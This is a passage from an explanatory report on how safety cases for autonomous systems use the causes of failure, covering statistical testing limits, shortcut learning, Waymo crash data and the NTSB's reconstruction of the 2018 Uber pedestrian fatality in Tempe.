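# Explaining why autonomous systems fail, and using the explanation in a safety case

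## What is a safety case, and where do the causes of failure fit into it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Usually the company that builds or runs the system writes it, and a regulator or an independent assessor examines it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use a nearly identical definition and stress that the case should begin with development and continue until the system is retired. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* explains that, for health software, compliance with a standard shows that developers followed certain technical rules, whereas a safety case usually has to show that they understood the relevant risks and dealt with them.

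Safety cases began in Britain, where the nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, which destroyed a North Sea platform and killed 167 people. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, describes the new rules in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). From May 1993, operators had to demonstrate to HSE that they managed safety adequately and kept the risk of major accidents as low as was reasonably practicable. Carmakers, hospitals and developers of the largest AI models have since adopted safety cases too. Safety cases have also failed badly. In 2006 fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, writes in *Zen and the Art of Safety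 Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the aircraft's recent safety case had left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the one that led to the fire. He called the culture behind it "paper safety", though he still thought safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

### Claims, argument and evidence

The safety case for an automated car that must brake for pedestrians might have as its top claim that the car is acceptably safe towards pedestrians on country roads. A claim is a statement that is either true or false and that somebody has to support. No single test can settle this one, so the engineers break it into narrower claims until a test result, an inspection record or a calculation can support each one. These results, records and calculations are the evidence. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims and gives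 grounds for believing the broad claim if the narrow ones hold.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete case of this kind. Their system, SMIRK, uses radar and a camera to brake for pedestrians. It runs only in a simulator, and it assists a human driver instead of replacing one. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out in full. Even for a deliberately narrow set of driving conditions, the method called for 34 separate items, from requirement lists to test logs. With SMIRK's numbers, a fragment of the automated car's case might look like this:

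- Claim: the car is acceptably safe towards pedestrians on country roads.
  - Claim: it brakes when it is about to hit a pedestrian.
    - Claim: within 50 metres, the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians.
      - Evidence: results on test images that played no part in training.
  - Claim: it does not brake for pedestrians who are not there.
    - Claim: within 80 metres, the rate of false detections per image is no more than 0.1%.
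      - Evidence: results on the same test images.

The second branch is there because sudden braking for a "ghost" can also kill, for instance when another car is close behind. Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, since the driver can still brake, and ghost braking as barely controllable. The first rating would not hold in a car with nobody watching the road.

The safety argument has to show why a 7% miss rate might be tolerable. At 72 km/h, a car reaches a pedestrian 80 metres ahead in four seconds, so a camera that takes ten images a second gives the detector about forty chances. SMIRK's requirements therefore also limit misses over time. In 99% of five-image sequences, the detector must miss the pedestrian in no more than one image. Paterson and colleagues similarly require stop signs to be detected correctly in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres.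 This reasoning assumes that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next much more likely.

Every claim also holds only under stated conditions. For automated driving, engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, which covers the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the system is meant to operate. In their stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues list rain, fog, ambient light, damage to the sign, how much of it is hidden, and the angle of glare. The safety case for the pedestrian-braking car has to cover low sun if the car may drive itself in the hour before sunset; otherwise, it has to include the claim that the car will not drive itself at that hour.

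Two notations for setting out such arguments are common. Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at York in the early 1990s, represents claims as rectangles, reasoning steps as parallelograms and references to evidence as circles. Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which the firm Adelard developed, uses the three elements in its name, and Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as something a reader can assess as true or false. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, which maintains Goal Structuring Notation, warns in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) that using the notation does not establish the truth of the argument.

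### Checking a system that nobody specified line by line

Verification means checking whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking whether meeting them is enough for safety in the world. Counting missed pedestrians against the 7% limit is verification. Asking whether 7% is low enough, or whether "pedestrian" includes a person in a wheelchair, is validation. Car engineers also use the two words to distinguish known dangers from unknown ones. In the process that Borg and colleagues followed, developers verify the system by testing it in hazardous scenarios they already know about. They validate it by searching for scenarios they have not thought of, and add any they find to the known list.

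Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate, whereas identifying the right assumptions about the environment is often the most error-prone part of the job. But verification can only be this accurate if there is a specification to verify against, as there is for conventional brake software. If the specification requires full braking when a pedestrian is confirmed and a collision is imminent, a reviewer can find the lines of code that do this and check them.

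A trained network has no such lines. Engineers collect images, label the pedestrians in them, and adjust the network's internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs match the labels. Paterson and colleagues describe this as approximating an unknown function. Some function *f* maps every possible image to the right answer, but nobody can write it down, since a single high-definition frame contains over six million numbers. Training produces another function, *h*, which roughly agrees with *f* on the examples and, the engineers hope, on other images. The examples take the place of a detailed specification. So if the training set contains few people with the sun behind them, the specification is in effect incomplete, although no line is missing from any document.

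What engineers can write down are constraints. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, shows how much even a simple one leaves out. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" has to say what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, how much of the body may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. Burton then puts the requirement in the form of a contract. For every input *i*,

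A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

where A is the set of assumptions about the operating conditions, M(i) is the system's output, and G is the guarantee that the output must satisfy. Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so Burton replaces it with a probability:

P(G | A) ≥ AC

The network must produce acceptable outputs for at least an agreed share, AC, of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, with inputs weighted by how often they occur in the operational design domain. Testing against such a threshold is a form of output verification, since it checks the network's outputs but not how the network produced them.

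### From low sun to injury

A car can hurt someone even when every part in it works as built. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in what engineers designed or trained the system to do. It leaves broken parts and other malfunctions to an older standard, ISO 26262.

Suppose the car is heading west late in the afternoon, and a woman is crossing the road with the sun low behind her. The low sun is the triggering condition. It activates a functional insufficiency, which is that the detector is poor at recognising backlit people because few of them appeared in its training images. The detector then reports no pedestrian, which is an error. One missed image would hardly matter, but the sun is still behind her a tenth of a second later, so the detector keeps missing her. Forty images give it little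 more chance of detecting her than one would. The car keeps its speed with a person in its path, and this is the hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. It may not lead to harm here, for example if she jumps clear.

The triggering condition usually has more than one part. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) includes the missed object as well as anything that made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an odd appearance. Low sun would not lead to a missed pedestrian if the road were empty. The same applies to sensors that involve no learning. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. It works as intended until a slower vehicle appears ahead on a curve, which it detects late.

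Burton's version of the chain adds a link at each end. The first is the cause of the insufficiency, such as too little training data or an unsuitable network design. The second is post-processing, which follows the error and may catch it, for example by checking whether an output is plausible. Burton calls the result a safety-related failure only when post-processing does not compensate for the error well enough to rule out an unsafe action.

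A failure is an event, here the car not braking for this woman on this afternoon. A failure mode is a recurring way of failing, such as missing pedestrians who have the sun behind them. A cause is something that made the difference between failing and not failing, and it may lie anywhere along the chain. A miss rate alone does not identify failure modes or causes. Seven misses in a hundred could be scattered at random, or they could all involve backlit people, which would be far more dangerous at sunset. Burton therefore allows requirements to constrain how errors are distributed as well as how many there are.

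In the ISO 21448 process, as Borg and colleagues summarise it, causes enter the safety case when engineers find an unacceptable risk. The engineers look for the triggering conditions behind the risk and judge how the system responds to them. They go on to testing if the response is acceptable and modify the system if it isn't. Burton describes the analysis as working both forward from a suspected weakness to the failures it could produce and backward from a failure found in testing to its origin. Either way, the car's safety case gains a new claim, that the detector finds backlit pedestrians reliably enough, and this claim needs its own evidence. Until someone supplies that evidence, the known weakness is what safety engineers call a defeater, a specific doubt that undermines the argument if it holds.

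### Finding the cause, and explaining it to whom?

So far we have assumed that low sun caused the detector to miss the woman. But low sun tends to coincide with long shadows, evening traffic and, in winter, dark coats, and any of these could also explain a log of failures that cluster before sunset. Engineers can separate the possible causes with an intervention, which means deliberately changing one thing while holding the rest fixed to see what it affects. In a simulator, they can raise the sun by thirty degrees and leave the road, the car, the woman and her coat as they were. If the detector now finds her, the position of the sun mattered. If it still misses her, they can put the sun back and change the coat.

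A counterfactual is a question about a case like the real one except for a chosen change. For example, would the car have braked that afternoon if a cloud had covered the sun? Nobody can rerun the afternoon, so the answer is only as good as the reconstruction it comes from. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same event. Perhaps the car would also have braked if its training data had included more backlit people, or if it had been moving more slowly. Developers cannot control the sunlight, but they can address the other causes by changing the training data or narrowing the operational design domain.

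It matters which link the engineers pick. SMIRK has a component that rejects camera input unlike the training data, to guard against ghost braking. In principle, this guard could discard a correct detection of a backlit pedestrian because the training data contained so few of them. The car would fail in the same way as before, and engineers who examined only the detector would find nothing wrong with it.

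The thing being explained can be an event, a model or a decision. Explaining an event means saying why the car did not brake for this woman. Explaining a model means describing what the network relies on across many inputs, such as strong contrast between a person's legs and the road. Explaining a decision to a user might mean showing "braking for pedestrian" on the dashboard. Doing one of these does not accomplish the others. Investigators might know that the network performs poorly in low sun and still find that a dirty lens caused this failure. The dashboard message might always be accurate but give no information about the pedestrians the car does not brake for.

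Borg and colleagues adopt a definition of explainability that depends on the audience, and for SMIRK they take the audience to be the assessor of the safety argument. An assessor needs grounds for believing that an explanation is true of the network and will still be true for pedestrians who appear in no test, whereas a driver mostly needs an explanation that is quick to grasp. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that SMIRK's networks do not actively explain their outputs.

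## Why may a record of correct outputs not be enough?

The makers of the pedestrian-braking car could answer the assessor by pointing out that it has driven a long way and braked every time it should have. How much this record proves depends first on how rare the failure is supposed to be.

### How long a clean record has to be

Let *p* be the chance of a failure in any one mile, and suppose it is the same for every mile and that a failure in one mile makes a failure in the next no likelier. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If the car really does fail at the rate *p*, a long clean record is a fluke, and engineers usually ask for enough miles that the fluke has a chance of at most 5%:

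(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and ln(0.05) is very nearly −3, so

n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Its "95% confidence" means that a car failing at exactly the rate *p* would have at least one failure, and so fail the test, 19 times out of 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the car is safe.

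| Claim | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| The detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians | about 43 pedestrians |
| The car causes no more than 77 injuries per 100 million miles | about 3.9 million miles |
| It causes no more than one death per 100 million miles | about 300 million miles |
| An aircraft system has no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours | about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years |

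A few dozen pedestrians are enough for the first row if they are a fair sample, so tests of a single component can look reassuring. The third row requires far more evidence. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, used the American death rate of the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles, which lowers the distance to 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

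The 300 million miles assume that no deaths occur. With one death, the distance rises to about 474 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it lies below a limit, requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock conclude that the better the car is, the harder its death rate is to measure, because there are fewer failures to count.

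The last row of the table comes from aviation. An airliner type may make up to a billion flights over its life, and regulators want no catastrophic failure in any of them. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that showing this would take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Their figure is a third of the table's because they use a looser standard, under which *n* hours without failure give roughly even odds of another *n*. They also think cars may need to come close to aviation's target. Germany has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and they quote a former head of Volkswagen who thought that even 320 deaths from driverless cars would be a disaster.

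Safety engineers recognized this problem long before robotaxis were in commercial service. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), written at NASA, Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could establish such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion that year. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels that can be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding class of software, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

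Butler and Finelli also considered a solution in which several teams write the program separately and the versions check each other. If each of two programs failed once in 32,000 hours, and they failed independently, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and proving that the failures are independent would take as much testing as before. The pedestrian detector has the same weakness when the sun stays behind the woman in all forty images.

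Airliners fly safely anyway, so something besides testing must support the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how design reviews and verification can provide that support. Suppose these leave engineers 95% confident that the software contains no dangerous fault. Testing then has to address only the remaining 5% of doubt, and *n* hours of testing without failure justify expecting about 10*n* more. If a small fleet flies 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to support that year, and the first year's flying then supports the second. The tenfold gain comes entirely from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems built on machine learning may not get this gain, and so may need the full amount of testing, because nobody can give comparable reasons for believing that a trained network is free of faults.

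### When the software or the city changes

The rule of three holds only if *p* stays the same throughout the miles already driven and the miles that the claim covers. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) observe in *Certified Control* that a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence gathered before it. Taken literally, this is too strict, because an update that changes the colour of the dashboard does not weaken the evidence about braking. But judging that an update is harmless requires knowing which parts of the software affect braking. This is hard to know for a retrained network, because training on a few thousand extra images of backlit pedestrians can change every weight, including those that helped the network to detect cyclists at night. The developers can rerun their stored test images overnight, but they cannot rerun 300 million miles of driving.

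A self-driving car's failure rate can change when it moves to a new city, even if the car itself stays the same. Suppose it fails once in every thousand encounters with a backlit pedestrian and almost never otherwise. Its failure rate per mile then depends on how often it meets pedestrians with low sun behind them. A city with long east-west streets and crowded evening crossings could triple that rate.

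Increasing the size of a fleet has a similar effect, even in the same city. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University who has studied the safety of automated cars for decades, expects every tenfold increase in a fleet to bring new problems. For example, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week will meet a situation that arises once in ten million miles about every two years, and its engineers may attribute it to bad luck. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported in June 2026 that it drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would meet the same situation about every two and a half weeks.

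### Right answers for the wrong reason

A network can also get an excellent record by relying on what researchers call a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers in the test data but has little to do with the task. The best-known cases come from chest X-rays.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used about 158,000 X-rays from three American hospital systems. They scored each network by how often it ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana.

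Part of the reason was where the patients came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against roughly 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a network could tell the two sources apart with more than 99.9% accuracy. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have scored 0.861. To test whether this difference helped the network, Zech and colleagues drew training samples in which both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, and others in which one had ten times the rate of the other. The tenfold gap raised the network's score at the two hospitals it had trained on, but not in Indiana.

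During the Covid pandemic, many teams trained networks to detect the disease using X-rays of infected patients from one collection and of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Their networks were almost perfect on held-out images from the same collections but far worse on images from elsewhere. They found that the features pushing the networks towards a Covid diagnosis included some in the lungs, but also the letters that radiographers place beside the body to mark left and right, and the position of the patient's shoulders.

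D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) showed that a good test score can fail to distinguish a sound network from an unsound one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they trained fifty copies of a standard image classifier on the same images, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies' accuracy varied by about a tenth of a percentage point on the ordinary test set, but by more than two points on heavily pixelated versions of the images. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test do not determine which of many functions the network has learned. If the fifty networks were pedestrian detectors, the evidence in the safety case would be practically the same for all of them, although some would cope with a degraded camera image noticeably better than others.

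Much larger models have since shown the same problem. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from medical questions that come with a scan or a photograph. The leading models of that year, including GPT-5, still answered many of the questions correctly. A high score on those questions was therefore poor evidence that a model could read a scan.

A common way to test a self-driving car's planner, the part of the system that decides where the car should go, is to compare the path it chooses with the one a human driver took in recorded traffic. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a planner that received the car's own speed and motion but no camera images. On a widely used set of recordings, it did about as well as planners that used camera images. The car was going straight in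 roughly three quarters of the recordings, so continuing as before was usually the right answer. A planner that cannot see the road is unsafe to use on one, but its record of correct outputs barely distinguished it from the others.

Checking outputs is still useful. Testing at another hospital was a better check on the pneumonia network's outputs, and it exposed the network's weakness. But the test did not explain why the score dropped from 0.931 to 0.815. Until Zech and colleagues traced the drop to the difference between the hospitals, a doctor at a fourth hospital could not tell whether to expect the higher score or the lower one.

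### Medicine often does without the mechanism

London (2019), a philosopher, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that people who demand explanations from AI hold it to a standard that medicine does not meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and why it works is still unclear. They had good reasons to use both drugs, because patients who took them did better.

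Convincing explanations can also be wrong, as they often have been in medicine. In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. It seemed clear that the drugs would save lives, but when researchers ran a controlled trial, more patients died on the drugs than on the placebo. London therefore advises restricting each AI system to specific tasks for which someone has demonstrated its accuracy and reliability. McCoy, Brenna and colleagues (2022) add in *Believing in black boxes* that evidence-based medicine has never required an explanation for acceptance, and they see no reason to require one for machine learning.

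This is a strong argument, and the shortcut studies do not refute it. London and McCoy could correctly reply that the hospitals in those studies needed broader trials. But the comparison with drugs fails for other reasons.

A drug stays the same from year to year, whereas a car company may replace its software within weeks. A randomised trial also assigns patients to the drug by chance, so it compares similar groups, but nobody assigns city streets at random to robotaxis and human drivers. The rule of three applies to drug trials too. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them develops liver failure, the trial has shown only that liver failure affects fewer than about one patient in a thousand. Doctors accept this uncertainty partly because the patient is already ill and may benefit, whereas a pedestrian crossing the road has not agreed to take part in a trial. Schneier's *AI vs. Human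 Drivers* quotes a critic who argues that a drug company whose trial has injured somebody cannot excuse itself by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier finds both this argument and the statistical case for automated cars compelling.

### What the robotaxi fleets have shown

When RAND published its calculation in 2016, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has since driven more than 220 million miles with nobody at the wheel, so some safety claims that could not be tested then can now be checked against its driving record.

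An independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, than human drivers in the same four cities. The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024 and about 222 billion human-driven miles.

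Calculating those percentages took a good deal of judgement. Companies had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. In *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the institute's announcement, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal records from several companies. They removed duplicates, events on private land and events that were not really crashes, which left 736 crashes. They then judged from each description whether a reasonable person would have told the police. For 159 the answer was yes or maybe, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car without a human driver. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which worked against Waymo.

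Waymo's 64 crashes are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that its overall crash rate was between 25% and 40% of the human rate, but they are too few to show much about particular kinds of crash. Only one involved a pedestrian, so the rate for pedestrians could have been anywhere from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. Three involved cyclists, slightly more than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The overall crash rate also varied by city. It was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, only 35% below it in San Francisco, and slightly above it in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on just two crashes.

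None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but this is weak evidence that the fleet has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. At the rate of the human drivers in the study, we would expect about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and a fleet no safer than they were would have had none about a third of the time.

Waymo's own table, published by March 2026, lists 5 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with the 66 the company would have expected from human drivers. This provides much of the evidence missing from the institute's data, which included only one pedestrian crash. By July, Waymo was reporting 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, over more than 220 million miles, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). In September the headline figure was 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

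Results from one company do not apply to another. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were crashing about four times as often as human drivers by Tesla's own benchmark, though over a far shorter distance. Most other operators do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### Koopman's objections

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman accepts that automated cars should do no more harm on average than human drivers. He thinks this is hard to show and, even once shown, is only a start.

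His first complaint is about the baseline. A new robotaxi with every modern safety feature, driving slowly on good roads, has an easier job than the average human driver, an average that includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in cars more than twenty years old. Teoh and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the same cities and leaving out motorways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human, but they could not adjust for the age of the cars or the time of day. Almost half of Waymo's crashes also happened with nobody in the car, which lowers the number of injuries without any better driving. This weakens the 81% figure more than the 68% one, since the latter includes crashes that caused only property damage. Other errors make Waymo look less safe. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out that police and insurers hear about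 a robotaxi's crashes more reliably than about minor ones between human drivers.

A dispute in New York shows how much the baseline can matter. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?* discusses a report by critics of robotaxis that compared Waymo with the city's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. Waymo had three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone in 220 million miles. Human drivers would have had about fifty over that distance, according to the benchmark behind Waymo's claim of a 94% reduction. But Waymo's rate is slightly worse than that of the New York fleet, which had 16 such crashes in 1.75 billion miles, although the margins of error overlap. The two human baselines differ by a factor of about 25. Differences in streets and in what counts as a serious injury probably explain much of that gap, since driving skill can hardly account for all of it. For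 injuries of any kind, where the numbers are larger, Waymo had 0.71 crashes per million miles and the New York fleet had 2.15.

Koopman is right that there is too little data on deaths. "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet," he says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, and he thinks it will take about a billion miles. City Journal reports two fatal crashes in Waymo's 220 million miles, and in neither was the person who died riding in the Waymo. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about 2.4 deaths would be expected over the same distance. A difference this small is not evidence for or against an improvement.

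He also argues that every software update, equipment change and new area can make past data a less reliable guide to future safety. Past results partly address this concern. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash rates 64% lower for Google's cars in 2017 and 55% lower for Waymo's in 2024. The latest figure is 68%, after years of updates and expansion into several new cities. This is decent evidence that the company's way of developing and releasing software has worked so far, but weaker evidence that next month's release will be safe, and weaker still that the cars will cope with a first winter in a city with heavy snow.

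Koopman raises an objection that no amount of data would answer. He imagines that all cars in the United States become automated and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Hardly anyone would call these cars safe, despite the lower total. Koopman calls such a concentration of harm a risk hot spot. In a safety case, it is a failure mode. A milder example would be a car that performs very well in general but fails to detect people with the sun behind them.

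Real averages seem to hide something similar. Gizmodo describes a study in which automated vehicles had 5.25 times the accident rate of human drivers at dawn and dusk, and about twice the rate when turning. Those figures may not apply to the fleets of 2026, but they show that breaking down the statistics can reveal where the risk is concentrated, if somebody thinks of the right way to break them down. Other failures never reach the crash statistics. A car that holds up an ambulance, for example, may do serious harm without crashing. According to a comment piece in Streetsblog, the federal road safety regulator warned in July 2026 that it had found a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police and other emergency workers.

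### Which claims can outcomes settle?

Outcomes can settle a claim about a system's average failure rate in surroundings where it has already been observed, if the failures leave a record and are common enough to count. For example, nobody needs to look inside the software to accept the claim that Waymo's driverless cars had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in these four cities up to the end of 2024. London's argument fully applies to this claim. A regulator deciding whether an existing service may continue could reasonably give the crash record more weight than any account of how the cars work.

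The top claim of a safety case usually goes beyond what such a record covers, because it concerns the future and often a new version or a new place. The claim has to be justified before the system has driven enough miles to confirm it. Otherwise, the public would be exposed to the system while that evidence is collected. A claim that the system is "acceptably safe towards pedestrians" also covers the backlit woman as well as the average pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human one does not by itself make a service "safe". A record for one part of the system also does not extend to the whole, since a driving model can correctly detect an obstacle and still hit it.

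Claims of this kind require an argument about causes as well as a record of outcomes, and that argument can show engineers what to test. Suppose they suspect low sun. To show that the detector misses no more than 1% of backlit pedestrians, they need about 300 independent encounters without a miss, which they could stage on a test track in a few weeks. Collecting the same encounters in ordinary traffic might take millions of miles, and the log would not flag them. But the 300 encounters are evidence about low sun only. If the real problem is dark winter coats, the detector could pass every test and still miss the woman in December.

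## What have investigations found behind real failures?

The most detailed public attempts to find out why autonomous systems fail are investigations of particular accidents. Two American agencies do much of this work for automated cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but cannot enforce them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, which for robotaxis are usually software updates.

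### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB used the car's recordings to reconstruct how the system had interpreted her. The data came mostly from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

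| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
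| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though she was partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The car detected the pedestrian early enough to stop but failed to predict that she would cross the road. The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, so it expected a vehicle or a bicycle in a lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions. This happened repeatedly with the pedestrian, so the system lost the series of positions that showed her walking across the road. It also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk.

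A second design decision mattered once the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about violent braking for false alarms, so if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, the system waited one second before acting so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the crash. The system then sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the speed of an impact.

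A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures puts the car about 22 metres from the woman when that second began. It would have needed about 21 metres to stop with the hardest braking the road surface allowed, which was more than Uber let the system use. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so if it had braked then, the car would probably still have hit her, but at far less than the actual 39 mph.

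The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Under ISO 21448, this was a functional insufficiency, and a search for broken parts would have found nothing.

The NTSB checked Uber's recordings of the car's speed and movements against data from separate Volvo modules. The operator said she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction, and records from a video service showed her account had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Four nights after the crash, police put an officer in dark clothes, holding a bicycle, at the same spot. A colleague driving the car could see the officer from 637 feet away, so darkness was a poor explanation for the crash.

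Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk with that system switched on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test centre, Thatcham Research, got similar results on a closed course with a standard car and a dummy.

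Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018 and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the original impact. In that version, Uber had made the system keep an object's past positions when its class changed, added crossing the road as a possible goal, and removed the one-second delay. The simulation is weaker evidence about the cause because it tested all of these changes together and could not show which were necessary for the earlier braking.

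The NTSB also did not really explain why the classification kept changing. In one passage it attributes the failure to recognise a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk, and in another it says that identifying objects is challenging for any such system. Uber could fix the predictions without knowing why the classification changed, because a system that keeps an object's past positions can detect that it is crossing the road even if its classification is uncertain.

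The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Uber crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed contributing factors, most of them at Uber. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the video recordings of operators. The NTSB found that people are very bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails, so Uber should have planned for an inattentive operator. A company that addressed only the probable cause might replace the operator without changing the software, staffing or supervision.

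Outcomes recorded before that evening would have suggested that the main danger was other drivers. Across all its test sites, Uber had recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016. Another vehicle had hit Uber's car in 33 of them, and Uber's car had not hit a pedestrian in any of the 37. Uber's test cars had also driven this route about 50,000 times without a death. By the rule of three, that shows only that the chance of a death was below about one in 17,000 per run, with a person at the wheel who could intervene. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The logs of those encounters may well have contained the same changing classifications, but a list of crashes would have left out the encounters that ended safely.

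### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

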